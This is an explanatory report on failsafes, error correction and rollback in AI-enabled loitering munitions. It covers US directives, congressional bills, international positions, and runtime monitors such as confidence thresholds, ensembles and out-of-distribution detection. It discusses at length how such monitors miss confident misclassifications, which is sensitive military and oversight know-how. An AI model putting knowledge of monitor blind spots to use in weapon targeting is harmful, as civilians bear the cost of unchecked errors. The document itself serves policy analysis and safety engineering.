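# Failsafe modes, error correction and rollback in AI-enabled weapons

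## What are failsafes, error correction and rollback in an AI-enabled weapon?

An AI-enabled weapon uses software trained on data to help navigate, or to help find, identify, select or engage targets. Such software is already routine in Ukraine. CSIS's *Defining Autonomy*, a 2026 paper from a Washington think tank, mentions automatic target recognition and help with navigation. The trained part is called a *learned component* because its behaviour comes from examples rather than from rules a programmer wrote.

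Engineers put safeguards around learned components because these components make mistakes that their designers did not foresee. A *failsafe* is a mechanism that moves the weapon to a less dangerous condition when something fails, for instance by holding fire. *Error correction* means both catching a wrong output while the weapon is running and later repairing the software that produced it. *Rollback* means returning fielded software, or the trained model inside it, to an earlier version known to work.

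### One munition, from launch to impact

An invented example shows where these safeguards apply. A brigade owns loitering munitions, which are small drones that carry a warhead, circle an area until they find a target and then dive into it. Twenty minutes ago, aerial reconnaissance spotted six armoured vehicles near a village. An operator marks a search area on a map, picks "armoured vehicle" from a menu of target types, sets a time limit of thirty minutes and launches one munition. Mistakes can occur even before launch. The reconnaissance may be out of date, the operator may have marked the wrong area, or the crew may have loaded a model trained for another region.

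In flight, the munition works out its position from satellite signals, which an enemy can jam (drown out with noise) or spoof (replace with false ones). A spoofed munition can search the wrong fields even if all its other parts work. The munition's camera takes thirty images a second. Smoke, low sun or dirt on the lens can degrade those images, and a plywood decoy can make them misleading, before any software processes them.

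Next, a neural network, the learned component in this weapon, classifies the objects in each image by drawing a box around each one and giving it a label and a score between 0 and 1. Hand-written code then treats any object labelled "armoured vehicle" with a score above 0.9 as a candidate. A farm tractor with a front loader may meet both conditions, and even rare errors of this kind add up when most vehicles are civilian. Suppose the network flags 95% of armoured vehicles and only 1% of other vehicles. If the search area holds six armoured vehicles and 600 civilian ones, the network will flag on average 5.7 armoured vehicles and 6 civilian ones. More than half of the candidates are civilian, although the network labels about 99% of all vehicles correctly.

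At target selection, more hand-written code picks one candidate, perhaps the nearest, and either requests the operator's approval or proceeds without it, depending on the settings. The choice can be wrong even if the label is right, because the vehicle may belong to the brigade's own side or be an armoured ambulance.

This munition then arms at the start of its attack dive, when its safety device removes the last barrier interrupting the chain that leads to the explosive. If the munition fails to arm, it lands as a dud, and if it arms too early, the warhead is live above the crew that launched it. The dive begins 400 metres from the target and, at 40 metres a second, lasts ten seconds. People may walk into the blast area in that time, so an attack that was right when the dive began may no longer be right at impact.

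### Autonomous, supervised or semi-autonomous?

Whether a person is involved between the classifier's output and the impact depends on how the army uses the munition. The usual terms come from the US Department of Defense's policy directive *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023). An *autonomous weapon* can, once activated, select and engage targets without further intervention by an operator. The example munition fits this definition if it picks a vehicle and dives unprompted. An *operator-supervised weapon* is an autonomous weapon whose operator can step in and end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". In this case, the munition would dive unless somebody pressed abort. A *semi-autonomous weapon* is intended to engage only individual targets, or specific groups of targets, that an operator has selected. Here the munition would send a picture and wait for the operator to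 select the target.

The directive counts a particular formation of tanks as a specific group, but not a model of tank. The menu entry "armoured vehicle" is therefore probably too broad for a semi-autonomous weapon. Just Security's *The Pentagon’s Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don’t Need an Overhaul*, a July 2026 article, describes a drone swarm sent against a tank formation that reconnaissance found twenty minutes earlier. The tanks scatter for cover before the drones arrive, and the directive leaves it unclear whether the swarm may then hunt for them one by one.

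The same hardware can also move between categories. Simmons-Edler, Lushenko and colleagues (2025), in *Military AI Needs Technically-Informed Regulation to Safeguard AI Research and its Applications*, point out that a loitering munition may switch between human-authorised and AI-executed modes as the mission changes. The arms company Anduril has marketed its Altius drones as having a supervising operator, but Just Security reports that its chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still makes the final decision on each engagement. So nobody can judge a weapon's safeguards from its hardware alone. An abort button backs up an earlier human approval in semi-autonomous use, but in supervised use it may be a person's only chance to catch an error.

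How many fully autonomous weapons are in use depends on the definition. Israel's Harpy drone, which has homed in on enemy radars since the early 1990s, arguably meets the US definition. CSIS sets a stricter one, under which a weapon must take a goal and work out its own route, target and method of attack. It concludes that no one has fielded a weapon that does this onboard, though Russia's V2U drone comes closest. Just Security calls the V2U autonomous, citing Ukrainian intelligence, and adds that it can reportedly select and engage targets without an operator. The public evidence does not establish what the V2U can do.

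There is no binding international definition of lethal autonomous weapon systems. On 4 September 2026 a UN expert group adopted a description by consensus, which EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026) quotes and criticises. It covers a combination of weapons and technological components that can together identify, select and engage a target, with loss of life and without intervention by the operator. The group's chair called this a "working characterization" and said, according to an automatic transcript from the United Nations, that it depends on what a system can do, regardless of what its designers intended. The US category of semi-autonomous weapons, however, depends on intention. A munition that could attack alone, but that its crew has set to require approval before attacking, might therefore be semi-autonomous under the US directive and autonomous under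 the UN text.

Neither wording is final. The UN text is non-binding, according to Reuters' *States reach agreement at autonomous weapons talks in Geneva*. A campaign group complained that states had watered down the definition in the last hours. In November a review conference allowed two more years for work on an instrument and left its legal status open, according to News' *UN sees progress on autonomous weapons regulation despite lack of binding treaty* (2026). A presidential memorandum of 5 June 2026 ordered officials to update the US directive within 90 days and review it every year after that.

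EJIL: Talk! objects that the phrase "operating together" in the UN text leaves the boundaries of the weapon vague. In a network, one drone may spot a vehicle, a distant computer may classify it and a munition may strike it, in combinations that change with the circumstances. A failsafe inside the munition then covers only the strike, although the error may have started when the vehicle was spotted or classified.

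### Failure, harm and the time that remains

The Department of Defense defines *failure* broadly, as any actual or perceived loss of intended function. It lists causes including coding errors, human error, jamming, decoys and unanticipated situations. An *unintended engagement* is the use of force against people or objects that commanders or operators did not mean to attack. It includes collateral damage beyond what the law of war, the rules of engagement and the commander's intent allow.

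A failure need not lead to an unintended engagement. If a munition's camera dies and it glides into a pond, it has failed without hurting anyone. An unintended engagement can also happen when no part is broken, such as when a munition mistakes a tractor for a target because of how its network was trained. A hardware self-test would find nothing wrong, so a failsafe triggered only by a malfunction will miss this most worrying case.

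The safeguards that can still help depend on how much time remains. During the dive, software has fractions of a second to act, and people are too slow because a new image arrives every 33 milliseconds. A *runtime monitor* is software that checks a learned component's inputs, outputs or effects while the component operates. In the example, it could compare each image with the previous one and find that the target box has jumped ten metres, which no ground vehicle can do in that time. It could then block the attack, or override the network by handing control to simpler code.

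Over seconds to minutes, the weapon can switch to a *fallback behaviour*, which is what it does instead of its task after a failure: circling, flying home or ending its flight. An operator can also abort on this timescale. Within the ten-second dive, the video has to reach the operator, who must recognise a tractor and press a button, and the command has to reach the munition. In an April 2026 paper, the advocacy group ARI calls on the US Congress to require at least five seconds for a human decision before any autonomous lethal engagement, with waivers for commanders and an exemption for time-critical defences. That minimum would take up half the example munition's dive, unless the munition kept circling while the operator decided.

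Correction and rollback take hours to months. If a munition strikes a tractor by mistake, analysts must first discover the error from recorded video. A single-use weapon destroys its memory on impact, so they depend on what it transmitted beforehand. Engineers then collect pictures of tractors, retrain the network, test it and send out a new version. Meanwhile, they may tell units to reload the previous version if it does not have the same fault. Neither correction nor rollback can undo the strike, and rollback restores software only in munitions still in their crates. If 500 munitions carry the same network, the same kind of tractor can cause the same error in all of them. Aborting one dive is faster than correction, but only correction can remove the fault from the other 499.

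### Fail-safe and fail-operational design

In other fields, engineers choose between two broad responses to a failure. A *fail-safe* design stops the task. For example, opening the guard on a machine tool cuts power to the cutter, and the factory loses a few minutes. A *fail-operational* design keeps the task going because stopping would be dangerous. An airliner needs its flight controls throughout a flight, so it carries several independent control channels, and the remaining ones take over when one fails.

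A loitering munition needs some of each. Its warhead can be fail-safe, staying inert unless it has power and a valid arming signal. Its flight controls can't just stop, because the explosive would fall on whatever was below. The mission as a whole often has no plainly safe state. If the munition flies home, it carries a warhead over friendly troops and may lead the enemy to the launch site. If it ditches, it may leave unexploded ordnance in a field that a farmer later ploughs. If it blows itself up in the air, fragments fall to the ground. If it circles, it must still do one of these things when its battery runs down.

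Holding fire over an empty field may be as safe as switching off the machine tool, but the brigade launched the munition because the armoured vehicles threatened somebody, and those people remain in danger if it does nothing. With a ship's gun that shoots down incoming missiles, the danger is immediate, because a missile may get through to the crew if the gun stops at every doubtful classification. The Department of Defense accounts for this by defining minimising failure as reducing unintended engagements to an acceptable level while still meeting the mission's objectives. The definition explicitly excludes reaching the lowest risk by "never engaging targets".

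Enemy jamming complicates the choice further, because if it reliably sends munitions home, it gives the enemy an easy defence. ARI argues for more human control but accepts that when communications fail, an autonomous platform can continue its mission while one without autonomy goes inert. It adds that in these same situations, nobody can recall a weapon that has picked the wrong target. Both points are correct, and no design avoids the conflict between them. A designer can decide which mistake is worse in a given setting, and the answer may differ between a munition near a village and a ship under missile attack.

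### Why learned components make this harder

Older automated weapons, such as the American air-defence systems Aegis and Patriot, run on hand-written if-then rules. ARI acknowledges that such systems have caused tragic accidents. After an accident, engineers could trace which rule had produced which action, but they often cannot do this with a learned component. Three properties of learned components interfere with failsafes.

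The most basic problem is that no complete specification exists. "Attack only armoured vehicles" is easy to write down, but nobody can turn it into a rule about pixels that covers every vehicle, angle, season and state of damage, so developers train a network instead. Training adjusts a very large number of numerical weights until the network labels a set of example images correctly. The examples stand in for the missing rule. Testers can sample the network's behaviour, but they have no full description to check it against. The network is also harder to repair. A programmer can change one faulty rule and leave the others alone, whereas retraining a network on tractors also shifts the weights it uses to recognise tanks. This can cause a *regression*, a fault that an update introduces into something that worked before.

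Learned components also make errors with high confidence. In many networks, the last step converts each label's raw score $z_i$ into a value $p_i = e^{z_i} / \sum_j e^{z_j}$, so that the values add up to 1. If the labels "armoured vehicle", "truck" and "background" get raw scores of 6, 2 and 1, "armoured vehicle" comes out at 0.98. This value only compares the labels with one another and does not measure whether the object resembles anything in the training data. A tractor, for which this network has no label, still receives one of the three. If it got the scores above, a failsafe that holds fire below 0.9 would not prevent the attack.

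Finally, performance changes with the surroundings even when the software stays the same. An *out-of-distribution input* is one unlike the data used to train the component, and accuracy on such inputs can fall quickly. ARI gives the example of a model trained on overhead images of Houston, which would do poorly over Russia or Germany. Simmons-Edler and colleagues describe a less obvious problem, in which developers may train a weapon on many landscapes but validate it only in temperate Europe. Each round of tuning then fits the weapon more closely to Europe and makes it worse in other places, even ones its training data included. These examples are illustrations, not battlefield incidents, but the underlying weakness is well documented in civilian AI.

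ARI states at one point that neither the operator nor the system can flag such errors in real time, and elsewhere in the same paper that neither can do so consistently. The weaker claim is easier to defend, because a runtime monitor can detect some unfamiliar inputs.

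## What do military rules and treaty drafts require?

The US directive that supplied the definitions above also sets duties for the people who design, test and field these weapons. It covers both semi-autonomous and autonomous weapons, so most of it applies to the example munition whichever way the brigade uses it. The directive is internal policy that binds everyone in the Department of Defense, but the department can rewrite it without Congress's approval.

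### Duties in the 2023 directive

The rule closest to a failsafe is the Department of Defense's requirement that a weapon complete its engagements within the time, area and other constraints that its commander and operator intended. If it cannot, it must end the engagement or get more input from the operator before continuing. The example munition therefore may not extend its own thirty-minute search or follow a vehicle out of the marked area. The directive does not specify what the munition should do instead, so landing in a field and detonating in the air would both seem to comply. Limits on time and area also do not prevent the munition from striking a mislabeled tractor inside the marked area during the thirty minutes.

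The directive requires that operators have clear procedures for switching the weapon's functions on and off. It also repeats the department's 2020 ethical principles for AI, one of which calls for the ability to "disengage or deactivate deployed systems that demonstrate unintended behavior". "Deployed" could mean a munition already in the air or a whole type of munition in service. If the brigade locks its remaining crates in a store, it has deactivated the type but has not stopped the munition that is already diving. Neither passage sets a time limit for a stop command to take effect. The closest the directive comes is its definition of an operator-supervised weapon, which says the operator must be able to intervene before damage becomes unacceptable.

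After fielding, the service that owns the weapon must watch for changes in its design or surroundings that call for new tests. For weapons that need senior approval, reviewers must also verify that a monitoring regime covers changes in the environment, the input data and how units use the weapon. People do this monitoring over weeks and months, and the directive does not expressly require a runtime monitor inside the weapon.

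Some evidence suggests that monitoring is a weak point in practice. In October 2026 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, reported on a survey of ten officials building ten AI weapons and tools for the Pentagon. Three of them did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their projects after deployment, according to KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026). The sample is small (the Pentagon has more than 300 AI projects), and some of the ten projects were at an early stage. The survey also measured the projects against a 2021 memo on responsible AI, which is weaker than the directive. Still, monitoring needs data links, storage and staff, which are hard to add late.

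The directive requires tests of any weapon that contains AI to confirm that engineers can rapidly reprogram its algorithms on new input data. If the weapon needs senior approval, reviewers must also verify before fielding that reprogramming is fast enough for "timely correction of any unintended system behaviors". The directive doesn't set a time limit for "rapidly" or "timely", and the right limit depends on how fast a unit uses its weapons. If the brigade fires 100 munitions a week, it will have used all 500 by the time a five-week correction arrives.

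Corrections can introduce new faults. Once a weapon has passed its initial operational testing, further changes must be tested to ensure that they have not degraded critical safety features. If an update adds a new operating state, such as circling while the operator decides, testers may also have to characterise how the weapon behaves in that state. A change to the *state transition matrix*, which sets out how the weapon can move between states, may require a new operational test of the whole weapon.

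These rules fit hand-written code better than a neural network. Retraining a network on pictures of tractors adds no operating state and may leave every safety interlock working, but it may also make the network worse at recognising ambulances. Whether that counts as a degraded safety feature depends on which safety features the programme has listed. The directive covers correction in some detail but does not cover rollback. It does not require a programme to keep an earlier version of its software or to be able to reinstall it.

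All of these duties are subject to the definition of minimising failure described above, which does not require that weapons never engage. The directive does not specify an acceptable rate of unintended engagements. It makes the under secretary for research and engineering responsible for overseeing the setting of minimum thresholds for risk and reliability. Until such thresholds exist for a given weapon, a programme can reject a failsafe because it holds fire too often, and outsiders have no figure they can use to dispute the decision.

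### Who checks, and who can waive the check

Three senior officials must approve most autonomous weapons before formal development and again before fielding. Semi-autonomous weapons with no autonomous mode are exempt from this review, as are operator-supervised weapons that defend crewed ships, occupied bases or uncrewed vehicles against objects such as missiles. A modified weapon needs a new review if changes to its algorithms, targets or surroundings take it outside the earlier approval. Retraining a network to ignore tractors would probably not require a new review.

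In cases of urgent military need, the deputy secretary of defense can waive the review at the request of any one of four officials. The waiver also removes the reviewers' checks on the monitoring regime and reprogramming speed. The design and testing rules, which are in other parts of the directive, still apply. A weapon fielded under a waiver must still end an engagement that would break its limits, but no senior official has to confirm beforehand that it will.

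### What changed between 2012 and 2023

The duties to monitor fielded weapons and to prove that weapons can be reprogrammed rapidly were new in 2023. The Department of Defense's earlier version, from 2012, contained a failsafe rule that has since disappeared. It required semi-autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms to be designed so that, if communications degraded or failed, they would not select and engage targets that an authorised operator had not already selected. A munition that lost its link while diving at a chosen vehicle could finish the attack but could not look for another vehicle.

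The 2012 rule required designers to rule out new attacks after a lost link. The 2023 text omits this requirement, but a munition that a crew can set to search for its own targets after losing contact has an autonomous mode and needs senior approval, unless another exemption applies. Reviewers now decide what the design rule used to settle, and the deputy secretary can waive their decision. The change matters most for behaviour that nobody planned, because the 2023 exemption for semi-autonomous weapons depends on how the department intends them to function.

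Other wording became looser too. The 2012 text required testing and training to "ensure" that weapons kept within their limits, while the 2023 text requires "sufficient confidence" that they will. The newer phrase is more realistic for learned components, because testers can only sample their behaviour. The 2012 text also required a regression test after each software change, while the 2023 text calls for the "best-available" methods. However, the 2012 rule on limits covered only the duration of an engagement, and the 2023 rule added its area and other constraints.

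The 2023 waiver clause also drops a 2012 exception that kept the legal review of a weapon from being waived. A separate paragraph still makes the military services responsible for legal reviews, but the senior officials no longer have to verify the review when a waiver is granted.

### The overdue update

In the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum/NSPM-11* (2026), the president ordered a revision of the directive by 3 September 2026. No revised text had been published by early December, though the department may have finished one without announcing it. The Pentagon is also building a command to use such weapons. Vincent (2026), in *Internal Pentagon memo sets near-term deadlines to firm up Autonomous Warfare Command*, reports a target of 1 October 2027 for its initial operations.

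The memorandum gives only a rough idea of what the update should contain. It directs agencies to eliminate "unnecessary barriers to rapid deployment" and also to make sure that their AI is reliable, robust, steerable and controllable. It defines *controllability* as the ability to monitor a system's operation and outcomes and to take corrective action as needed. Because the definition does not specify who must act or how quickly, it could support strong rules on abort commands and rollback, or almost none. The memorandum also defines *AI incident response*, which includes remediation and recovery after a malfunction, but its public text contains no requirement that uses the term.

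One provision requires agencies to ensure that no company can disable, degrade or materially modify an AI system that troops depend on without the government's knowledge and approval. The military reason is that a supplier should not be able to switch off a weapon during a war. But a supplier that discovers a dangerous fault also needs an official's approval before it can restore an earlier model in every munition, so the speed of a rollback depends partly on how fast that official answers.

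### Two bills in Congress

US senators responded in June 2026 with proposals to put parts of the directive into law, where the department could not remove them by itself. Senator Adam Schiff introduced the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*, or HALO Act, which would restore the lost-link rule and extend it from semi-autonomous to autonomous weapons on uncrewed platforms. This is a large extension because armed forces want autonomous drones partly for their ability to keep fighting under jamming, and the bill would forbid the drones to pick new targets while jammed.

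The rule could be read strictly or loosely. It bars attacks on individual targets, specific groups, or "general classes or specific types of targets" that an operator has not previously selected. On the strict reading, the example munition must stop searching when it loses its link, because the operator never selected an individual vehicle. A manufacturer could argue that selecting the class "armoured vehicle" from the menu is enough. If courts or officials accepted this argument, the rule would lose most of its effect.

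Several other parts of the HALO Act go further than the directive:

- A weapon that cannot keep within its limits must end the engagement until both an operator and a commander have evaluated the situation. The directive lets it carry on after input from the operator alone.
- Operators must receive feedback in real time or nearly so, including on the quality of the data the weapon relies on.
- The department must keep records of target selection, decision logic and operator actions, and maintain a central repository of failures and unintended behaviour. Analysts investigating the tractor strike would need both.
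- Within 180 days of the law taking effect, the department must review the weapons it already uses and immediately cease using any that it cannot certify as compliant.

The last of these is the closest any American proposal comes to a compulsory recall. But the same passage lets the department submit a justification for "continued use of the system pending remediation", which is hard to reconcile with ceasing all use. The exemptions contain another drafting problem. For urgent defence in which nobody is likely to be hurt, the bill exempts systems that intercept incoming munitions "or unmanned aircraft systems". The drafters presumably meant systems that shoot down drones, but the clause is numbered in a way that exempts the drones themselves.

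The HALO Act was referred to the Senate Armed Services Committee on 8 June, and wtfvote.us' *A bill to provide for design and safety requirements* (2026), which tracks the bill, lists no action since.

The *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, a bill from Senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed, would make it policy to "maximize uses of autonomy" while maintaining rigorous human oversight. Operators would have to retain a means to disengage or deactivate a weapon that shows unintended or illegal behaviour. As under the directive, tests would have to confirm that engineers can reprogram the weapon rapidly. Each weapon would need a new review every three years, which would catch slow changes in its surroundings that no single update reveals. However, a "substantially similar variant" would count as already approved, and a weapon with a retrained network might well qualify.

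The Coons–Reed bill has no lost-link rule, and it weakens the rule on limits, perhaps by accident. The directive requires a weapon to be designed to stay within its limits and to stop or seek operator input if it cannot. The bill joins these conditions with "or" so, read literally, it requires no fallback if a weapon designed to stay within its limits fails to do so. The bill also exempts operator-supervised defensive weapons from its deactivation and testing duties, whereas the directive exempts them only from the senior review. A further exemption covers weapons without continuous human monitoring if the secretary of defense finds them safer and more reliable than supervised alternatives and no congressional defence committee objects within 30 days.

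This bill has the better prospects. *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (Liang, 2026) reports that the Senate Armed Services Committee put provisions that largely match it into the annual defence bill. The committee also adopted an amendment by Senator Kelly against removing humans from the "kill chain", the steps from finding a target to striking it. The amendment would effectively override the president's memorandum, according to Small Wars Journal (2026).

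Congress has not yet passed the defence bill. Greenberg Traurig's *Defense Readout* (2026), a law firm's briefing from mid-November, reports that a Senate vote to open debate failed in July, that the House passed its own version eight days later, and that committee staff were negotiating a compromise. If Congress does not enact one by 3 January 2027, both versions lapse. Reed is then in line to chair the Senate committee and could try again.

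### A shared call to test rollback

None of these American texts mentions rollback. The word appears in a document that American, Chinese, Indian and European experts completed in December 2024 after nearly two years of unofficial talks. *Military Artificial Intelligence Test and Evaluation Model Practices* (2024), a summary from the Washington think tank CNAS, says the participants wanted to find out whether they could agree on how to test military AI. They agreed on 22 practices. The full text, *AI Military Model Practices for TEVV* (test, evaluation, verification and validation), calls for realistic tests of error identification and correction and of "rollback/failsafe modes especially in high-risk LAWS" (lethal autonomous weapon systems).

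The experts also recommend that test plans set the conditions for updating fielded models and define the tactical units' part in it, so that a brigade would know who may load a new version and when. They call for retesting before each move to a different environment, and for corrective action if a weapon stops meeting its performance goals. They urge special care with weapons that continue to learn while deployed, since these can drift into untested states. Rollback is also harder for such weapons, because each munition may by then hold a slightly different model.

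Chinese and American experts agreed on this wording, which suggests that rollback is not contested in principle. The participants spoke for themselves, so the text does not commit either government. It also does not define a rollback mode or give a time or success rate for one.

### Allies, China and the United Nations

Western governments' shared principles mostly repeat one provision in different wording. NATO's 2021 principles for the use of AI call for the ability to detect and avoid unintended consequences and to disengage or deactivate systems that behave in unintended ways. The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, which the United States launched in 2023, calls on endorsing states to do much the same. Both closely follow the Pentagon's 2020 ethical principle, so their agreement reflects a common origin more than separate judgements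 about what works. Neither is legally binding.

Britain's JSP 936, a 2024 Ministry of Defence directive on dependable AI, binds the ministry. It relies mainly on risk management. Named senior officers are accountable for the AI in their organisations, and projects must assess and control its risks throughout its life. The directive therefore requires someone to consider whether a failsafe is adequate, but leaves that judgement to each project.

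In a 2018 paper to the UN expert group, China listed five features of the weapons it would ban, one of which is that nobody can terminate them once they have started. In 2022 it described acceptable autonomous weapons as ones that humans can suspend at any time. The ban would be easy to avoid, because a state could exempt a weapon by adding an abort button, even one that works only while the radio link does.

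At the United Nations, the United States and several allies have proposed limiting autonomous weapons through mechanisms for self-destruction, self-neutralisation or self-deactivation. A *self-destruct* mechanism blows the munition up, a *self-neutralising* one makes it unable to function, and a *self-deactivating* munition stops working when an essential part such as its battery runs out. The expert group's working drafts have included similar language, without specifying a failure rate. States have agreed on such figures before, in a 1996 protocol on mines under the same convention as the current talks. It requires at least 90% of remotely delivered anti-personnel mines to destroy themselves within 30 days. It also requires a backup that deactivates the rest, so that no more than one in 1,000 still works as a mine after 120 days.

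A binding treaty on AI-enabled weapons is not close. More than 120 states have called for one, but the United States and Russia have resisted. The talks run by consensus, so either country can block a text, including during the two further years that the November review conference granted.

### Which duties can a tester check?

A duty is specific enough to test if an engineer could turn its wording into a trial that a weapon passes or fails. Only some of the duties now in force in the United States meet that standard, and the clearest rule on what a weapon should do when it loses its communications link is not binding.

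| Duty | Where it stands | Whom it binds | Specific enough to test? |
|---|---|---|---|
| End the engagement or ask the operator if limits cannot be met | Department of Defense, 2023 | The US department | Yes, once the crew has set a time and an area |
| Let operators deactivate functions | Department of Defense, 2023 | The US department | Partly: no deadline for the command to work |
| Monitor after fielding | Department of Defense, 2023 | The US department | Partly: a reviewer can check that a regime exists, not that it finds enough |
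| Reprogram fast enough to correct unintended behaviour | Department of Defense, 2023 | The US department | Not until someone sets a time |
| Show that updates have not degraded safety features | Department of Defense, 2023 | The US department | Yes, for features that the programme has listed |
| Select no new targets after a lost link | Department of Defense, 2012; HALO Act | Nobody: replaced in 2023; not enacted | Yes: cut the link and watch |
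| Renew approval every three years | Coons–Reed bill | Nobody: not enacted | Yes |
| Test rollback and failsafe modes | *AI Military Model Practices for TEVV* | Nobody | Not without a definition of success |
| Be able to disengage or deactivate a misbehaving system | NATO principles; Political Declaration | Political commitment only | Partly: no deadline or success rate |
| Assess and control AI risks throughout a system's life | JSP 936 | The British ministry | Partly: each project sets its own measures |
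| Allow humans to suspend the weapon at any time | China's 2022 position | Nobody | Yes, including under jamming if "at any time" is literal |
| Make remotely delivered anti-personnel mines self-destruct and deactivate | 1996 mines protocol | States that have joined it | Yes: it gives rates and days |

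## How can a weapon tell that its own AI is wrong?

A weapon can hold fire when its AI is wrong only if something detects the mistake in time, and a neural network gives no direct sign of one. It runs the same arithmetic on a tractor as on a tank and produces a label either way. A runtime monitor has no correct answer to compare that label with, so it has to use something else, such as the network's past record, other networks, the training data, a second sensor or the laws of motion. Each comparison exposes some errors and misses others.

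### How much a monitor can gain

Suppose a munition's camera passes over 1,000 objects, of which 10 are targets. The classifier finds 95% of the targets and wrongly flags 2% of everything else. On average it raises 9.5 correct alarms and 19.8 false ones, so only about a third of its alarms are right. If $\pi$ is the share of objects that are targets, $s$ the share of targets found and $f$ the share of other objects wrongly flagged, the share of alarms that are right is

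$$\frac{\pi s}{\pi s + (1-\pi) f}$$

Adding a monitor that rejects 80% of the false alarms and 10% of the true ones would leave about 4 false alarms and 8.6 true ones. This raises the share of alarms that are true to about 68%, but the weapon now misses about 1.4 of the 10 targets on average, up from 0.5.

One alarm in three is still wrong, which is a high error rate for a weapon that strikes without human approval. A second monitor with the same rates would raise the share of correct alarms to 91%, but only if its mistakes were independent of the first one's. They probably wouldn't be, because the four remaining false alarms are likely to be the objects that look most like targets, and a similar monitor would pass most of them again. The result also depends on how common targets are where the munition flies. If only one object in 1,000 is a target, the share of correct alarms is 18% even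 with the first monitor, so a test over a tank park will overstate the accuracy of a weapon meant for use near a village.

### Confidence thresholds and calibration

The cheapest monitor is a confidence threshold: the weapon holds fire when the network's score falls below, say, 0.9. This helps only if the scores mean something. A detector is *calibrated* when its scores match how often it is right, so that about 80% of detections scored 0.8 are correct, as *Generalization Under Scrutiny* (2026) defines the term. Testers can measure the mismatch by sorting detections into bins by score and computing the *expected calibration error*:

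$$\text{ECE} = \sum_b \frac{n_b}{N}\,\left|\text{acc}_b - \text{conf}_b\right|$$

Here $n_b$ is the number of detections in bin $b$, $N$ is the total, $\text{acc}_b$ is the share of the bin that is correct, and $\text{conf}_b$ is its average score.

In December 2021, Major General Daniel Simpson described a US Air Force experiment with a target recognition program, according to Defense One's *This Air Force Targeting AI Thought It Had a 90% Success Rate*. The program first processed data from a sensor that viewed a single surface-to-surface missile at a slant. It then received data from a second sensor, which viewed several missiles from almost directly above. The program was right about 25% of the time but reported 90% confidence. Simpson called it "confidently wrong" and blamed the training data. If all its scores were close to 0.9, the calibration error was about 0.65, and a confidence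 threshold of 0.85 would have rejected almost none of its outputs. Simpson gave no sample size, and the sensor, the angle and the number of missiles all changed together, so it is unclear which change caused the errors.

Engineers can adjust the scores after training. The usual method, *temperature scaling*, divides every raw score by a number $T$ before converting it:

$$p_i = \frac{e^{z_i/T}}{\sum_j e^{z_j/T}}$$

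They choose $T$ using labelled images that the network did not train on. The tractor in the earlier example had raw scores of 6, 2 and 1. With $T = 2$, its score for "armoured vehicle" drops from 0.98 to 0.82, and the munition holds fire. But a real tank with the same raw scores also drops to 0.82, because the formula depends only on the raw scores.

The chosen $T$ also works only for images like those used to choose it. In an experiment in *Expectation Consistency Loss* (2026), a network learned to read digits from two image collections and was then tested on a third. Its calibration error was about 1.5% on the familiar collections and 16.2% on the new one, although the ten digits were the same. *Monitoring the calibration of probability forecasts with an application to concept drift* (2025) develops a way to track calibration in service and correct it as conditions change. Engineers could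 use this approach, but they would need to know what each object really was, and they would rarely learn that from munitions that destroy themselves on impact.

A threshold therefore catches errors where two labels score about equally, such as when smoke hides half a vehicle, but misses the errors with high confidence scores that matter most in unfamiliar surroundings.

### Ensembles

An *ensemble* is a group of networks that engineers train separately, usually on the same images but from different random starting weights. The weapon can average their outputs, or treat disagreement among them as a warning. Both methods address errors that arise by chance in training, which tend to differ from one network to the next.

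In *The Comparability of Model Fusion to Measured Data in Confuser Rejection*, Flynn, Ebersole and Zelnio (2025) tested this on military vehicles. Two of the three work at the Air Force Research Laboratory. The study used synthetic aperture radar, which builds a picture from radar echoes collected at different angles. Each network trained mainly on simulated radar images of ten target types and three *confusers*, vehicles it should reject. Some networks also trained on up to 250 real images. The test used only real images, including some of confusers absent from training.

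To decide whether to reject a vehicle, the researchers measured the size of the signal in each network's second-to-last layer, $P_m$, and averaged it over all $M$ networks:

$$F = \frac{1}{M}\sum_{m}\lVert P_m \rVert_2, \qquad \text{reject if } F < \delta$$

Training had raised $F$ for targets and pushed it towards zero for confusers. The separation score in the table is the chance that a random confuser has a lower $F$ than a random target, so 0.5 is no better than guessing and 1 is perfect.

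| | Accuracy on targets alone | Separation of targets from confusers | Overall accuracy with rejection |
|---|---|---|---|
| One network, simulated images only | 43% | 0.82 | 41% |
| 25 networks, simulated images only | 35% | 0.80 | 32% |
| One network, plus 250 real images | 86% | 0.91 | 71% |
| 25 networks, plus 250 real images | 92% | 0.95 | 74% |

The ensemble helped when the networks were trained on some real data, but it made every figure worse when they had none, because all 25 had learned from the same flawed simulations and averaging reinforced their shared errors. The best version, which used an extra trained layer to combine the outputs, reached an overall accuracy of only 76%, and many of its mistakes were confusers labelled as targets. Running 25 networks also takes about 25 times the computing of one, which is hard for a small munition that has 33 milliseconds to process each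 image.

Ensembles do not solve the calibration problem either. *Confidence Calibration under Ambiguous Ground Truth* (2026) cites a finding by Ovadia and colleagues that the calibration of ensembles and similar methods degrades significantly when the data shift.

### Out-of-distribution detection

*Out-of-distribution detection* asks whether an input resembles the training data at all. One common measure is the *energy score*, here in the form used by *Face-trace* (2026), a paper on artificially generated faces:

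$$E(x) = -T \log \sum_k e^{z_k/T}$$

Low energy indicates a familiar input. Suppose a real tank gets raw scores of 12, 8 and 7, while the tractor again gets 6, 2 and 1. The differences between the scores are the same, so the AI labels both vehicles "armoured vehicle" with a confidence of 0.98. But with $T = 1$ the tank's energy is −12.0 and the tractor's is −6.0. A monitor that rejects inputs with energy above −9 would stop the attack on the tractor. Engineers can set this limit without any examples of unknown objects, for instance by choosing the value that rejects 5% of known ones. Other detectors measure the distance between an input's internal features and those of the training images.

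In practice the two groups overlap. *Open Horizons* (2025) compared four such measures on three general-purpose image networks, with limits set to reject 95% of unknown inputs. The best combination, energy scores on a network called CLIP, also rejected 38% of the known inputs. With an older network, ResNet-50, energy scores rejected 85% of the known inputs. If the munition in the base-rate example lost 38% of its correct alarms, it would find about 6 of the 10 targets.

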